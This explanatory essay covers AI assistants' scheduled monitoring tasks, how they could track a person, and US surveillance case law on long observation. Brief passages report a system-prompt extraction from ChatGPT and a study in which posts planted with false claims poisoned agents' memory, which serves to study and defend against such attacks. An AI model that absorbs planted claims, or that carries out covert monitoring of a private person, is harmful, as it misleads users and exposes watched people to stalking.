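# Continuous monitoring of a person through scheduled AI agent tasks and alerts

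## How scheduled AI tasks work and how they could be turned on a person

An AI assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, that carries out requests written in ordinary language. The large ones can search the web, read documents and, with permission, go through the user's email. For their first few years, they acted only when asked. Since 2025 their makers have added scheduled tasks. The user writes an instruction, the company that operates the assistant (the provider) stores it, and the assistant carries it out later, once or repeatedly, whether or not the user is present. A monitoring task is a scheduled task that checks for changes and alerts the user only when it finds a relevant one.

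Most people will use monitoring tasks for flat listings, parcels and product launches, but the tasks can also track a person. A reporter could use one to follow a minister's statements, and someone else could use one to find a former partner who has moved away and does not want to be found. People call the tool dual use because much the same instruction works in both cases, with a different name in it. They disagree about which cases are acceptable. Some judge by whether the watched person made the material public, some by how long the monitoring lasts, and some by who is watching and why.

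### From keyword alerts to monitoring tasks

The monitoring task developed from the keyword alert, which Google has offered for many years. The user picks a keyword, software matches it against new content, and the user gets what Android Authority describes as a ping when a match appears.

OpenAI released its first version of scheduled tasks in ChatGPT in January 2025, as a beta for the Plus, Pro and Team plans (Weights & Biases, *OpenAI launches Scheduled Tasks in ChatGPT*). The software developer Simon Willison got ChatGPT to print its instructions for the feature and published them in *ChatGPT reveals the system prompt for ChatGPT Tasks* (2025). They show that OpenAI had monitoring in mind from the start. The tasks they list include reminders, scheduled searches and "conditional tasks", in which the model regularly checks something and notifies the user if a condition is met. The instructions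 suggest running conditional tasks weekly, or more often for anything time-sensitive.

Google followed in June 2025 with scheduled actions in its Gemini app. Citron (2025), in *Plan ahead with scheduled actions in the Gemini app*, presented them as a way to get calendar summaries and other routine updates. On 17 June 2026, OpenAI gave ChatGPT a Scheduled page for managing tasks and made monitoring a separate type of task that can search the web or the user's connected apps, as Engadget's *ChatGPT now has a hub for scheduled tasks* (2026) reported. Free users got access on 25 August, when, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, the company also added tasks that respond to events in other apps and links for sharing tasks.

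Google's newer product, called "information agents", is the closest to the old keyword alert, and The Next Web's *Google wants Search to work while you sleep* (2026) described it as the next evolution of Google Alerts. The agents run around the clock inside Google Search and look through blogs, news sites and social posts for changes relevant to the user's question. Google's May 2026 announcement, *A new era for AI Search*, gives the examples of a flat hunter waiting for listings and a fan who wants to know the instant a favourite athlete announces a sneaker deal. The second example already involves following a named person, though athletes usually want such deals publicised.

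### What happens in one run

A harmless scheduled task might tell a reader when a novelist announces tour dates. A timer starts each execution of the task, called a run. The software then assembles a prompt for the language model from the stored instruction, any notes from earlier runs and a description of the available tools, such as web search. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop that follows. The model selects a tool, the software runs it and adds the result to the prompt, and the model processes the longer prompt and selects again. The loop ends when the model signals that the job is finished or reaches a maximum number of steps.

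The run then compares its fresh observation with the last good one. Nous Research, which publishes a self-hosted agent called Hermes, describes the precautions this requires for a task that watches prices. The agent ignores parts of a page that change on every visit. It treats a page that failed to load as "unknown" and never replaces the last good observation with an error message, since otherwise the page's return would look like a change. It also keeps a fingerprint of the last alert so that the same offer does not trigger a second one. A task that watches a novelist's website needs the same precautions.

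The system then determines whether to alert the user. This can be simple arithmetic when the task tracks a price, but when it tracks a novelist's tour dates, the model has to judge whether the new material fits the user's instruction. A keyword alert for "tour" or "dates" would miss "Glasgow, see you in March", which a language model will usually recognise as a tour announcement. If the novelist has a common name, a keyword alert also returns results about everyone who shares it, while a model can filter out those about, for example, a dentist. The model can make mistakes, and when a run produces no alert, the user never finds out what it discarded.

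A keyword alert also matches only text, and much of what people post is pictures. Current models can read both. OpenAI lists visual reasoning among the uses of GPT-6.1 Terra, one of the models in ChatGPT Work, its agent for longer jobs, so a model can now read a tour date on a photographed poster. OpenAI does not document how thoroughly a scheduled run examines the images on a page, so some monitoring tasks may miss such details.

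Finally, ChatGPT's monitoring tasks can use information from previous runs, according to OpenAI's help page *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*. This prevents repeated alerts. It also lets later runs interpret a post in light of what earlier ones found, which keyword alerts don't do.

An agent's memory can also preserve errors. For *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a copy of a social network for AI agents, planted false claims in its posts and let agents read them during background checks. The claims misled the agents' later answers at rates of up to 61%. Routine saving moved the false material into long-term memory at rates of up to 91%, by which time the agent had lost track of its source. The researchers tested claims about software, finance and academic references on an agent version from January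 2026, so the figures do not transfer to claims about people. But a rumour about a watched person could pass from a background check into a confident later answer in the same way.

### How often, and how many

OpenAI changes ChatGPT's limits every few months. As of late November 2026, it allows three active tasks on its Free and Go plans, five on Plus, ten on Business and Edu, and fifteen on Pro and Enterprise. Free users can run a task at most once a day, in a loose window such as "morning". Eligible paid plans allow hourly runs and exact times. A Plus subscriber who ran all five tasks hourly would get 120 checks a day, and a Pro subscriber who ran all fifteen would get 360.

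Event-triggered tasks run when a new Gmail message, a Slack message or activity on a GitHub code project comes in, rather than on a timer. OpenAI restricts them to plans above Go and caps them at 30 runs an hour and 720 a day across all of a user's tasks. They monitor what arrives in the user's own accounts, and the supported events do not include a stranger's new post on a social network.

A monitoring task can have an end condition that stops it. It may also pause if it is inactive, if it needs the user to do something, or if the user archives or deletes the conversation it came from. The user can share a task through a link, which includes the title, instructions and schedule but not the creator's name or any earlier results. Anyone who opens a link from a personal account can read the full instructions. An eligible recipient can schedule a separate copy, which remains even if the creator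 later deletes the link. If the task is about a person, sharing it can let several people monitor that person without anyone rewriting the instructions.

All these limits concern volume. They ration computing and keep users from getting too many notifications, and they apply equally whether a task tracks a parcel or a neighbour. They do little to prevent someone from watching one person, since a single daily check on a free account is enough to follow most people's posts.

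Other providers offer similar features. Google's *Create & manage schedules for tasks in Gemini Spark* describes clock-based schedules, monitors that react to incoming email and monitors that follow a topic, all in Gemini Spark, Google's agent for longer jobs. Li's *Google AI Mode starts rolling out Search agents* (2026) gave Spark's interval as fifteen minutes in June, but the shortest clock-based schedule Google now lists is hourly. Claude's scheduled tasks run on Anthropic's computers even when the user's own is asleep, and Anthropic's *Schedule recurring tasks in Claude Cowork* lists tracking topics and competitors among the common uses. xAI's *Automations in Grok* (2026) introduced the feature in Grok, where each run is a fresh request with the same instructions and current data, and the user can read any past run in full. LatestLY's *Elon Musk Announces New Grok Feature* reported that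 Musk, xAI's founder, said scheduled prompts can include searches of the social network X, which gives tasks access to a large body of personal posts.

| Product | Maker | Shortest timed interval | Active tasks allowed | Events that can start a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | OpenAI | Hourly; daily on Free | 3 to 15, by plan | Gmail, Slack and GitHub activity |
| Gemini Spark | Google | Hourly | 50 | Incoming Gmail; developments on a topic |
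| Claude Cowork | Anthropic | Hourly | No figure given | None listed |
| Grok | xAI | Daily | No figure given | Incoming email, for subscribers |

Google warns that Spark's monitors are "still not ideal for tracking fast-moving data", such as ticket sales. The delay would make these products clumsy for following a person minute by minute, but it would hardly matter to somebody learning a person's habits over a month.

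Agents that run continuously may replace separate scheduled runs. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced "dots", always-on agents that take a goal and keep working on it between conversations, each on its own cloud computer. Since late October, some American subscribers have been able to receive unprompted text messages from their dots. Such agents have no fixed number of daily checks that anyone could count or cap.

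### Agents on the user's own machine

In every case so far, a provider stores and runs the task. Self-hosted agents don't need such a provider. The best known is OpenClaw, a free program released in November 2025 that people install on a computer they control and talk to through ordinary messaging apps. Pirch and colleagues report that by May 2026 it was the sixth most-starred project on GitHub, the main code-sharing site, where users star projects they like.

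A new OpenClaw installation has a recurring "proactive check" switched on. According to *Heartbeat migration*, part of the project's documentation, the check runs every 30 minutes by default, keeps private notes between runs and sends nothing when nothing has changed. The owner can edit its schedule and instruction or add other jobs, and no subscription plan limits the number of tasks.

Pirch and colleagues highlight that such agents work with the owner's files and account credentials, and gain new abilities through add-ons written by third parties. Their research is about the danger to the owner, and they found that several protections failed under quite modest attacks. For a watched person, it matters more that no company stores the schedule or has to approve it. If the owner pays for a commercial model over the internet, the model's provider still receives each run's text and could refuse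 it, but an owner who runs an open model at home doesn't send the text to anyone.

### What a task can reach

How much a task can learn about someone depends greatly on whether it can access public pages, pages behind the user's own login or the user's connected accounts.

Public pages are the simplest source to monitor because a scheduled run, like any visitor, can read them without anyone's permission. For a person being watched, these include open social media profiles, news reports, club results and an employer's staff page.

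Pages behind a login show what the watched person has chosen to share with the user or with a group that includes the user, such as posts for approved followers or on a members' forum. Assistants have only recently gained access to such pages. Since August 2026, ChatGPT Work has been able to complete tasks on some websites that require a sign-in, and the session may stay open for later tasks. When Gemini Spark works through the Chrome browser on the user's computer, it can open every site the user can, according to Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks & workflows in Gemini Apps*. This route is still awkward for unattended monitoring. Spark needs the computer awake to use that browser, requires confirmation before a browsing task, and in its remote browser has to stop at a sign-in page until the user takes over. Perplexity, an AI search company, also keeps site logins out of its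 ordinary background runs, according to its *Scheduled Tasks in Computer*. These products change monthly, so such limits are not a reliable protection.

Connected accounts are services the user has linked to the assistant, such as email, calendars, contacts or photo libraries. The assistant reads them through an authorised connection instead of navigating a website. For example, OpenAI's plugin for Apple Messages can search the user's text conversations on a Mac. This data is in one sense the user's, but much of it is about other people. A shared family calendar records where several people will be, and the assistant can read it once any one of them has connected it.

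The combination of sources matters more than any one source. Google describes Spark as drawing on connected apps, past chats, signed-in websites and location for a single job. An assistant can learn a good deal from a public post that would mean little to a stranger by comparing it with old emails the same person sent the user.

### How a monitoring task differs from a one-off search

A one-off search for a person is a single request to find or profile them, and it ends with the answer. An assistant with web access can do this thoroughly, and the result may be more intrusive than anything a scheduled weekly check on a novelist would produce. The sensitivity of any one answer therefore doesn't distinguish a one-off search from a scheduled check.

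A monitoring task differs from a search first in who has to act. After a search, a user who wants to know more must decide to look again, which takes a little time and perhaps causes a little embarrassment. A monitoring task removes that decision. TechRadar's *I just tried ChatGPT's new 'Scheduled Tasks' feature*, which describes using it for saxophone practice and children's games, reports that it saved "small moments of mental effort" rather than enormous amounts of time. When the task monitors a person, those are the moments when the user might have reconsidered. An hourly task performs about 8,760 checks a year after one decision, and any approval the provider gave at the start covers posts that nobody had yet written.

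A single search shows what is on the web about a person that day, while a monitoring task reports what has changed and when, such as a new workplace or two weeks of silence from someone who normally posts every evening. A task that runs hourly can read a post that its author deletes a few hours later, which a search the following week would miss. It can also alert the user while an event is still going on.

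A determined person could get most of this by hand, checking the same profile every hour and keeping notes, as people did long before AI assistants existed. But they had to stay awake and motivated to keep doing it. A monitoring task continues after the user stops paying attention, until it meets its end condition, the user remembers to delete it or the provider pauses it.

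## The view that anyone may keep watching what a person has made public

Plenty of people would accept all of that and deny that it matters. Somebody who reads the same newspaper columnist every morning for ten years does nothing wrong on any of those mornings, and nothing wrong over the ten years either. On this view, a monitoring task that follows a person's public posts is the same habit with less effort. The argument has three steps:

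1. Anyone may look at what a person has made public.
2. A schedule only saves the labour of looking.
3. If every act in a series is permissible, so is the series.

On this view, anyone may keep watching public material for as long as they like. Judges and civil-liberties lawyers developed most of this reasoning in disputes about police trackers and web scrapers (programs that copy data from websites), so it needs some adapting to apply to AI assistants.

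### What anyone could have seen

The best-known authority for the freedom to look is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Knotts* (1983). Minnesota narcotics officers suspected a man of buying chemicals to make drugs. With the seller's consent, they hid a beeper, a small radio transmitter, in a drum of chloroform and followed the car that carried it into Wisconsin. When the driver began evasive manoeuvres, the officers gave up the chase and also lost the beeper's signal. About an hour later, a receiver in a helicopter picked up the signal at a secluded cabin, where officers later searched and found a drug laboratory. Knotts, who occupied the cabin, argued that monitoring the beeper without a warrant violated the Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unreasonable searches by the government.

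The Court disagreed, holding that a driver on public roads "voluntarily conveyed to anyone who wanted to look" where he was going. The justices admitted that the officers could not have found the cabin by sight alone, but thought this made no difference because a police car could in principle have followed him the whole way. The test was therefore what an observer could have seen, whether or not anyone was there to see it. The same reasoning covers a profile that an assistant loads at three in the morning, since any member of the public could have loaded it then, even if nobody would have.

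The Court did not object to automation either. It cited its earlier ruling that callers gained no extra privacy in the numbers they dialled when automatic switches replaced human operators. It also rejected the complaint that beepers made the police more effective, saying, "We have never equated police efficiency with unconstitutionality."

*Knotts* supports a single look much better than months of watching. The officers tracked one journey, and nothing in the record suggested that they used the beeper after locating the drum at the cabin. The defendant, Knotts, warned that the same logic would allow 24-hour surveillance of any citizen, but the justices put that question off until such "dragnet-type" practices appeared. The case is also only about when the police need a warrant. A private person has never needed one to follow a neighbour's posts, which tells us little about whether they ought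 to do it.

### Adding up the looks

The clearest argument for allowing prolonged watching comes from Judge Sentelle's (2010) dissent in *United States v. Jones*. A federal appeals court in Washington had ruled that four weeks of warrantless GPS tracking of a suspect's car was an unreasonable search, and Sentelle dissented when it declined to rehear the case. He argued that a driver's expectation of privacy in any one trip is zero, and that "the sum of an infinite number of zero-value parts is also zero." He granted that a month of trips might reveal more than the same trips taken one at a time, but he did not see how that gave the driver a right he had lacked on each day.

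Sentelle also asked at what point long watching turns public movements into private ones, and found no answer in his colleagues' opinion. He argued that the expectation of privacy belongs to the person observed, so an observer's intentions cannot create one. Anyone who wants to judge monitoring by its purpose has to answer that objection. The Supreme Court has since been more protective of drivers than Sentelle was, but his reasoning is still the tidiest defence of the third step.

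Adding up permitted looks can justify continuous watching only if each look does the watched person no harm at all. The law often tolerates an act because its harm is too small to bother with, and small harms add up. It is fine to phone a neighbour once at dinner time, but not forty times in an evening. A defender can reply that the neighbour notices the calls, whereas silent reading goes unnoticed. That difference seems real, but the dispute is then about whether watching can wrong someone who never notices it.

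### The right to read by machine

The court case closest to a monitoring task is *hiQ Labs, Inc. v. LinkedIn Corporation*. hiQ used bots to collect public LinkedIn profiles and sold employers a product named Keeper, which it said could identify the employees most likely to be recruited away. In May 2017 LinkedIn ordered hiQ to stop, citing the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the American anti-hacking law of 1986. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld a preliminary order that let hiQ continue. Berzon (2022), who wrote the opinion, reasoned that the law punishes people who get past a barrier such as a password, which a public web page does not have.

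LinkedIn argued that many members would not want their employers to learn that they might be job-hunting. The court answered that employers could always check the public profiles for changes themselves. It also pointed out that LinkedIn's own Recruiter product alerts recruiters when a person they follow edits a profile, without that person's knowledge. Companies were selling alerts about named individuals years before AI assistants had scheduled tasks.

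In 2018 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, argued that a scraper can do nothing that a human with a web browser cannot. It quoted the law professor Orin Kerr, who compared posting information on the web and then barring someone from it to "publishing a newspaper but then forbidding someone to read it." LinkedIn had compared hiQ's bots to the GPS tracker in *Jones*. EFF replied that hiQ's access was different only because LinkedIn didn't like it.

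After hiQ's earlier victory, a district court found in November 2022 that the company had breached LinkedIn's user agreement (Proskauer, 2022). The two sides settled a month later. *hiQ v. LinkedIn Wrapped Up* (ZwillGen, 2022) reports that hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment, agreed to stop scraping and had to delete the data and software it had built. The settlement set no precedent, so the Ninth Circuit's reading of the anti-hacking law survives. But the case was a dispute between two companies over who could use the data, and the people whose profiles hiQ collected were never parties to it. The Ninth Circuit found that hiQ had probably not hacked anything, but did not decide whether it had treated those people fairly.

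A more recent decision deals directly with AI assistants. Amazon had sued Perplexity, whose assistant can shop on Amazon for a user. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers. The judges called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). This comes close to the second step, since it treats the assistant's looking as the user's own.

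However, the ruling was narrow, and the judges expressly left open whether Perplexity might be liable on other grounds, such as tort. The facts also differ from those of most scheduled tasks. Only the browser on the user's own computer contacted Amazon, according to EFF's brief to the court (2026), whereas a scheduled task usually runs on the provider's computers. A court might well treat the user as the reader in that situation too, but the Ninth Circuit has not yet had to decide.

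### Accountability, and the cost of refusing

The argument so far shows at most that watching is allowed, but its defenders also think much of it is valuable, and their favourite example is journalism. In the Amazon case, the civil-liberties group ACLU (2026) and the Knight First Amendment Institute told the Ninth Circuit that reporters and researchers depend on automated tools to hold powerful companies to account. They described how ProPublica and the Texas Tribune used a language model to sort hundreds of hours of recordings from the investigation into the 2022 Uvalde school shooting, work that became a Pulitzer finalist. They also repeated a judge's comparison, from an earlier ruling, of scraping to "using a tape recorder instead of taking written notes."

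Most of the examples in that brief involve companies or public bodies, but the argument extends easily to a named official, and repeated checking matters more there. A reporter who wants to catch a minister in a contradiction needs the old statement and the new one, and may need a copy of a pledge from before somebody edited it. Pluralistic's *How To Think About Scraping* makes a similar case for the Internet Archive, which since 1996 has visited every website it could find, as often as it could, and kept copies of pages that later vanished. According to the essay, "Scraping against the wishes of the scraped is good, actually." A large part of the reason to keep records of officials' statements is that officials would often prefer that nobody did.

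Another argument for this view is practical. If assistants refused to follow named people, they would hinder reporters, fans waiting for tour dates and anyone keeping up with a local councillor. A determined watcher would go back to checking by hand or install a self-hosted agent that no provider supervises. EFF (2017) made a similar argument in the hiQ case, writing that bots serve good ends as well as bad ones and that treating automated reading as a crime would discourage the useful kind. A later EFF statement adds that general barriers to bots would also damage accessibility tools for disabled people.

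### Whether posting is consent

A person who posts publicly invites others to read the post. It is less clear whether they also invite anyone to keep watching them for months, and the hiQ record contains some evidence on this. LinkedIn offers a "Do Not Broadcast" setting, which stops the site from notifying a member's contacts of a profile change but leaves the change visible on the page. Recruiter sends no alert about such changes either. More than 50 million members had used the setting at some point, including about a fifth of the active users who updated their profiles in the year to July 2017. Many members appear to have been content for others to find a change but did not want anyone alerted to it, as a monitoring task would do.

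Berzon doubted that people with public profiles expected privacy in them. She wrote that many members may simply have wanted to spare their contacts a stream of annoying notices. The figures don't show which explanation is right. Berzon still found some merit in the district court's remark that a public setting does not imply consent to every use by every third party.

Some people never actively chose to make their information public. EFF itself observed that LinkedIn makes profiles public by default because its business depends on it. The ACLU brief cites *Public by Default*, a 2018 project in which Hang Do Thi Duc scraped the payment app Venmo to show how transactions exposed by default could reveal intimate details of particular users' routines. The project was valuable research, as the ACLU says, but it also showed that a stranger with worse motives could have learned the same details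 from the same pages.

Even people who post deliberately usually have a particular audience in mind. According to Real Life's *Fair Game*, the research firm Nielsen once gathered highly personal information about discussion board users' mental health, a practice Nielsen says it has stopped. Those users were presumably writing for others with similar troubles.

The view is easier to defend if it doesn't rely on consent. A columnist doesn't consent to being read by people she dislikes, but once she publishes, she has no right to choose her readers. If she wants that right, she can write for a closed list. The Ninth Circuit made a similar point about LinkedIn's members, saying that those who wanted to keep changes from an employer could make their profiles private and remove the employer as a contact. But this position puts the whole burden on the person watched. To shut out one former partner,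 a freelance photographer would also have to hide from every future client, while the former partner would lose nothing.

### Whether the labour protected anyone

The effort of looking may have protected people, though the second step treats it as a mere nuisance. American law has a similar concept, "practical obscurity", which roughly means that information can be open to all and still be hard enough to gather that hardly anyone does. *The Great Scrape*, an article in the *California Law Review*, notes that the Supreme Court has recognised a privacy interest in the practical obscurity of personal data in some public records.

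The ACLU brief argues that most of the new tools involve "no discrete activity that could not be accomplished manually", and also that they automate work that would otherwise take a prohibitive amount of time. Both claims are true, but defenders of automated access can't treat the time saved as huge for reporters and negligible for everyone else. If the work is trivial, harmless users lose very little from a refusal, because they can do the checking themselves. If it is prohibitive, the labour used to protect the people being watched, and automation has removed that protection.

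Any resolution depends on how much material there is to check. No newsroom could read the 3.5 million documents in the federal government's Jeffrey Epstein release by hand, but checking one person's profile takes a minute. When the target is one person, the work of checking has only ever stopped watchers who lost interest after a few weeks. The claim that refusals merely push watchers into manual checking is therefore true of obsessive watchers but not of half-hearted ones. How much this exception matters depends on how many half-hearted watchers there are.

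Defenders usually propose punishing misuse and leaving observation unrestricted. In 2021 the Supreme Court held that the anti-hacking law does not cover people who obtain information otherwise available to them for improper motives, so other measures have to address those motives. Berzon listed breach of privacy and breach of contract among the claims that might still succeed against a scraper. Stalking statutes also cover some watchers. EFF accepted that websites could continue to block abusive behaviour by technical means.

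The law treats cars this way, although people also use them to follow each other. The weakness of this approach is that a watched person can complain only after discovering the watcher, and they can't detect a monitoring task that reads public pages until the user acts on an alert. By then, the harm the law was supposed to deter may already have happened.

### Officials and private people

None of these objections has much force when a reporter tracks a minister's speeches. The minister gave them to the public, in a job that exists to serve the public, and has staff to deal with the consequences. Citizens have good reason to want someone to keep track of what the minister says. The same is true of official statements by a police chief or the head of a large company. In these cases the view seems to me correct, and an assistant that refused the task would be protecting people from scrutiny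 they have no right to avoid.

 

How far that argument applies depends on the material as much as on the person. It covers a minister's voting record but not photographs that show which school the minister's children attend, because voters don't need that information. Some people fall between public figures and private citizens, such as a shopkeeper with a popular account or someone who was in the news for a week.

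The accountability argument doesn't apply to watching a private individual, which leaves only the permission to look. Sometimes the watcher is the more powerful party. Keeper let employers watch their own staff for signs of leaving, and the Ninth Circuit acknowledged that an employer who spotted such signs might cut the employee's access to sensitive information or dismiss them. Someone defending that, or a former partner's daily check on a private person's running-club results, can't use the reporter's reasons. They have to rely on Sentelle's argument about the sum of public observations, and on the hope that the law will catch dangerous watchers in time.

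## The view that long observation is a wrong that single looks are not

Sentelle wrote his line about the sum of zeros to dispute a ruling by three of his colleagues, which is still the fullest statement of the opposite view. They held that a month of watching can take something from a person that no single look during that month takes. If they were right, a monitoring task does more than save the labour of one-off searches, even when every page it reads is public.

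The argument developed in American cases about police tracking, most recently the Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), decided five months ago. Like *Knotts*, these cases bind only governments, but the judges had to explain why watching someone for a long time is wrong, and much of their explanation doesn't depend on who is watching.

### A month of driving

The ruling that Sentelle attacked is the D.C. Circuit's *USA v. Lawrence Maynard* (2010), which also decided the appeal of Antoine Jones, a nightclub owner whom police suspected of dealing cocaine. They put a GPS device on his Jeep after their warrant had expired and recorded its position around the clock for 28 days. The government relied on *Knotts*, the beeper case, and pointed out that officers could lawfully have followed the Jeep on every trip. Judge Ginsburg wrote for the court that the test is what a reasonable person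 expects others might actually do, not what they could lawfully do. A stranger might see a man drive to the shops, but the chance that one stranger will see all his trips for a month is "essentially nil".

Ginsburg also answered the possible argument that Jones had exposed his month of movements piece by piece. His answer has become known as the mosaic theory. Long observation shows what a person does repeatedly, what they never do and which things they do in sequence. An observer learns little about a woman from one visit to a gynaecologist, but a good deal more if she goes to a baby shop a few weeks later. An observer can also learn something when a person stops going to church.

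No single trip reveals any of these facts, so adding up what each trip reveals will never produce them. Sentelle assumed that the whole is the sum of its parts. Ginsburg, borrowing from the psychologist Kurt Koffka, preferred to call it "something different than the sum of its parts."

The prosecutors themselves had relied on the idea that a month of positions reveals more than the separate trips do. At the trial they told the jury to look for a pattern that would recur over the coming weeks. The court reversed Jones's conviction because the other evidence against him was too weak to make the error harmless.

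Ginsburg also had a precedent about paper records, a 1989 Supreme Court decision that let the FBI withhold people's rap sheets, which list their arrests and convictions, even though each entry was already on public record somewhere. The justices recognised a privacy interest in the compilation that was separate from any interest in the individual entries.

The opinion is weakest on watching by eye. Ginsburg declined to say whether a month of ordinary visual surveillance would also be a search, and Sentelle's dissent saw no difference between the two. If the pattern is what matters, it should not matter whether a device or a detective records it. Ginsburg's reply was mostly practical. Following someone continuously for a week takes several officers, whereas another week of GPS costs effectively nothing, and the government could not name one case of visual surveillance that the ruling would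 affect. That reply doesn't apply well to public posts, because anybody can check one profile every day for a year. A defender of this view therefore has to accept that a person who does this by hand may also be doing wrong.

At least one court has taken this view of a private watcher. Ginsburg cited a 1972 judgment that Ron Galella, a photographer who pursued Jacqueline Onassis, had invaded her privacy by "endless snooping". But Galella also got physically in her way, so the case is a poor test of watching that goes unnoticed.

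### From four weeks to seven days

When Jones's case reached the Supreme Court in 2012, all nine justices agreed that the police had conducted a search. The majority opinion relied on the police physically attaching the device to his car, so the 28 days of tracking were irrelevant to its reasoning. The mosaic theory survived in two separate opinions, which five justices wrote or joined, according to Kerr's *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (2012).

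Justice Alito, writing for four justices, accepted short-term tracking on public roads but thought four weeks was "surely" too long, at least for most crimes, because nobody had expected the police to record a car's every movement for that long. Justice Sotomayor asked instead whether people expect the government to gather their movements in a way that reveals their beliefs and sexual habits "more or less at will". She added that even short-term monitoring can disclose a great deal.

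*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) concerned records of the masts a mobile phone had connected to. Police investigating a string of shop robberies obtained 127 days of Timothy Carpenter's records from one phone company and ordered seven days' worth from another. The records showed his approximate location an average of 101 times a day. The Court held that obtaining seven days of records was a search, and in a footnote it left open whether obtaining records for some shorter period might not be one.

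Part of the reasoning in *Carpenter* was that, before digital technology, following a suspect for long was so difficult and expensive that the police rarely did it, and people came to rely on that. The other part was that phone records let the police "travel back in time". The police need not decide in advance whom to follow, because they can pick a person today and find out where that person was last spring.

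### Kerr's question

Orin Kerr has been the theory's most persistent critic. He grants that the worry behind it is legitimate. But American courts have traditionally judged each step of an investigation separately, and if no single step was a search, then there was no search. Judges who assess the steps together have to decide how long is too long. If 28 days is too many, Kerr asked, what about 14, or 3.6? He also noticed that the three opinions in favour of the theory used different tests. Ginsburg considered what a stranger could have observed, Alito considered what would surprise the public about police methods, and Sotomayor considered how much the government could learn at will. Kerr predicted that the technology in dispute would be obsolete by the time courts had settled these questions.

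One of his puzzles applies almost exactly to scheduled tasks. Suppose the police leave a GPS tracker on a car for 28 days, and it switches on for one hour each day. Is that 28 days of monitoring, or 28 hours? If only the active time counts, a task that spends a minute a day reading a profile would add up to 28 minutes in four weeks.

This puzzle, at least, has a decent answer. The mosaic theory is about what the watcher learns, so the length that matters is the time from the first look to the last. Twenty-eight short looks spread over a month will show a person's routine, whereas 28 hours of continuous watching will show little more than one day.

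The general objection is harder to answer, and people have tried several ways. Alito's "surely" relies on some cases being clear even when the boundary is not, just as a persistent neighbour can clearly become a nuisance though nobody can say which phone call made the difference. This settles extreme cases but not the ones in the middle. In *Carpenter*, the Court took a cruder approach and named a number of days that was certainly enough. Justice Kennedy, dissenting, called the result an "arbitrary 6-day cutoff". It is arbitrary, but so are speed limits and voting ages, which work well enough. The law professor Christopher Slobogin went further and drafted a model statute with fixed time limits for police surveillance. David Gray and Danielle Keats Citron, also law professors, proposed in *The Right to Quantitative Privacy* (2013) that courts stop counting days and ask whether a technology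 makes broad and indiscriminate surveillance possible.

Kerr's objection is much stronger against the mosaic theory as a rule for courts than as a moral claim. A police officer has to know before acting whether to get a warrant, and a judge has to be able to check that decision afterwards. But a person wondering whether it is decent to keep watching someone they used to live with doesn't need a specific number of days. The objection regains some of its strength against a company that wants its software to apply the theory, because software needs a rule.

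### Two hours

The Supreme Court returned to the question in *Chatrie*, decided on 29 June 2026. After a bank robbery in Virginia, police obtained a warrant requiring Google to hand over location data for phones within 150 metres of the bank. They eventually received two hours of Okello Chatrie's movements, along with his name. The records came from Location History, a Google service that logged a phone's position about every two minutes and could locate it to within 20 metres. The government argued that two hours was too short to count as a search.

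The Court rejected that argument by six votes to three. Writing for the majority, Justice Kagan repeated Sotomayor's point that a short stretch can reveal a visit to a psychiatrist or a compromising visit to a motel as easily as a long one. She also noted that the police in the Court's leading wiretap case had recorded only 18 minutes. In a footnote, she put a version of Kerr's question to the government. If the free period were six hours, could an officer ask for 6 a.m. to noon and then again for 12.30 to 6.30 p.m.? Kagan concluded that there should be no free period. Alito dissented. He still thought that the law should distinguish brief tracking from long tracking, and that hard questions about where to draw the line were an "inevitable byproduct" of doing so.

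In 2012 Kerr recommended that, if courts had to extend protection, they should rule that certain steps are always searches. *Chatrie* does roughly that for phone location data, but Kerr's *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae* (2026) supported the government. He later described the opinion as surprising and expansive in Stanford Law School's *Stanford’s Orin Kerr on Court’s Decision Requiring Warrant for Google Location Data*. Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* described it as "narrow and incremental".

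| Case | What the police obtained | Length | Decision | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Knotts* (1983) | Beeper signal from a drum | One journey | No search | Round-the-clock surveillance |
| *Maynard* (2010) | GPS positions of a car | 28 days | Search | Equally long watching by eye |
| *Jones* (2012) | The same positions | 28 days | Search, because police attached a device | Whether length alone is enough |
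| *Carpenter* (2018) | Phone-mast records | 7 days | Search | Shorter periods |
| *Chatrie* (2026) | Google Location History | 2 hours | Search | Whether the warrant made it reasonable |

Privacy scholar Daniel Solove concluded from the decision that the length of surveillance no longer determines whether it is a search (TeachPrivacy, 2026). Stevens & Lee's *Chatrie and the Future of Digital Privacy* suggested that the decision may end the mosaic theory in practice. That seems right for phone location data, because if two hours of it are always a search, there is no need to combine shorter periods to find one. Kagan set *Knotts* aside partly because phones follow their owners off the public road and into homes, and she compared Location History to a private journal. Public posts are different, because a post on an open web page does not track its author into the home and is not like a private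 journal. Where each look is innocent, aggregation is still the main argument that a long series of looks might not be.

### The runner and the former partner

The mosaic theory explains what long observation reveals, but it doesn't fully explain why revealing it wrongs anyone. Two philosophical accounts of privacy try to explain why. For example, a woman who is not a public figure belongs to a running club that posts results, group photos and the meeting place for its Tuesday session on a public page. A man she used to live with has an AI assistant read the page every day and tell him anything new about her.

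After two months he might know which evenings she runs, that she was absent for three weeks in spring, and that she now usually stands next to the same person in the photos. This is very little compared with a GPS record. The club may post three times a week, while *Carpenter* involved about a hundred positions a day. But these are the kind of habits and departures from habit that Ginsburg described, and he could not learn them from any single post.

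The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, set out in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) and the book *Privacy in Context* (2010), holds that information remains subject to the norms of the setting in which people shared it. She describes a flow of information by who sends it, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind of information it is and on what terms it passes. A doctor may tell a specialist about a patient's heart but may not tell the patient's employer the same thing. The categories "public" and "private" are too coarse to capture this difference.

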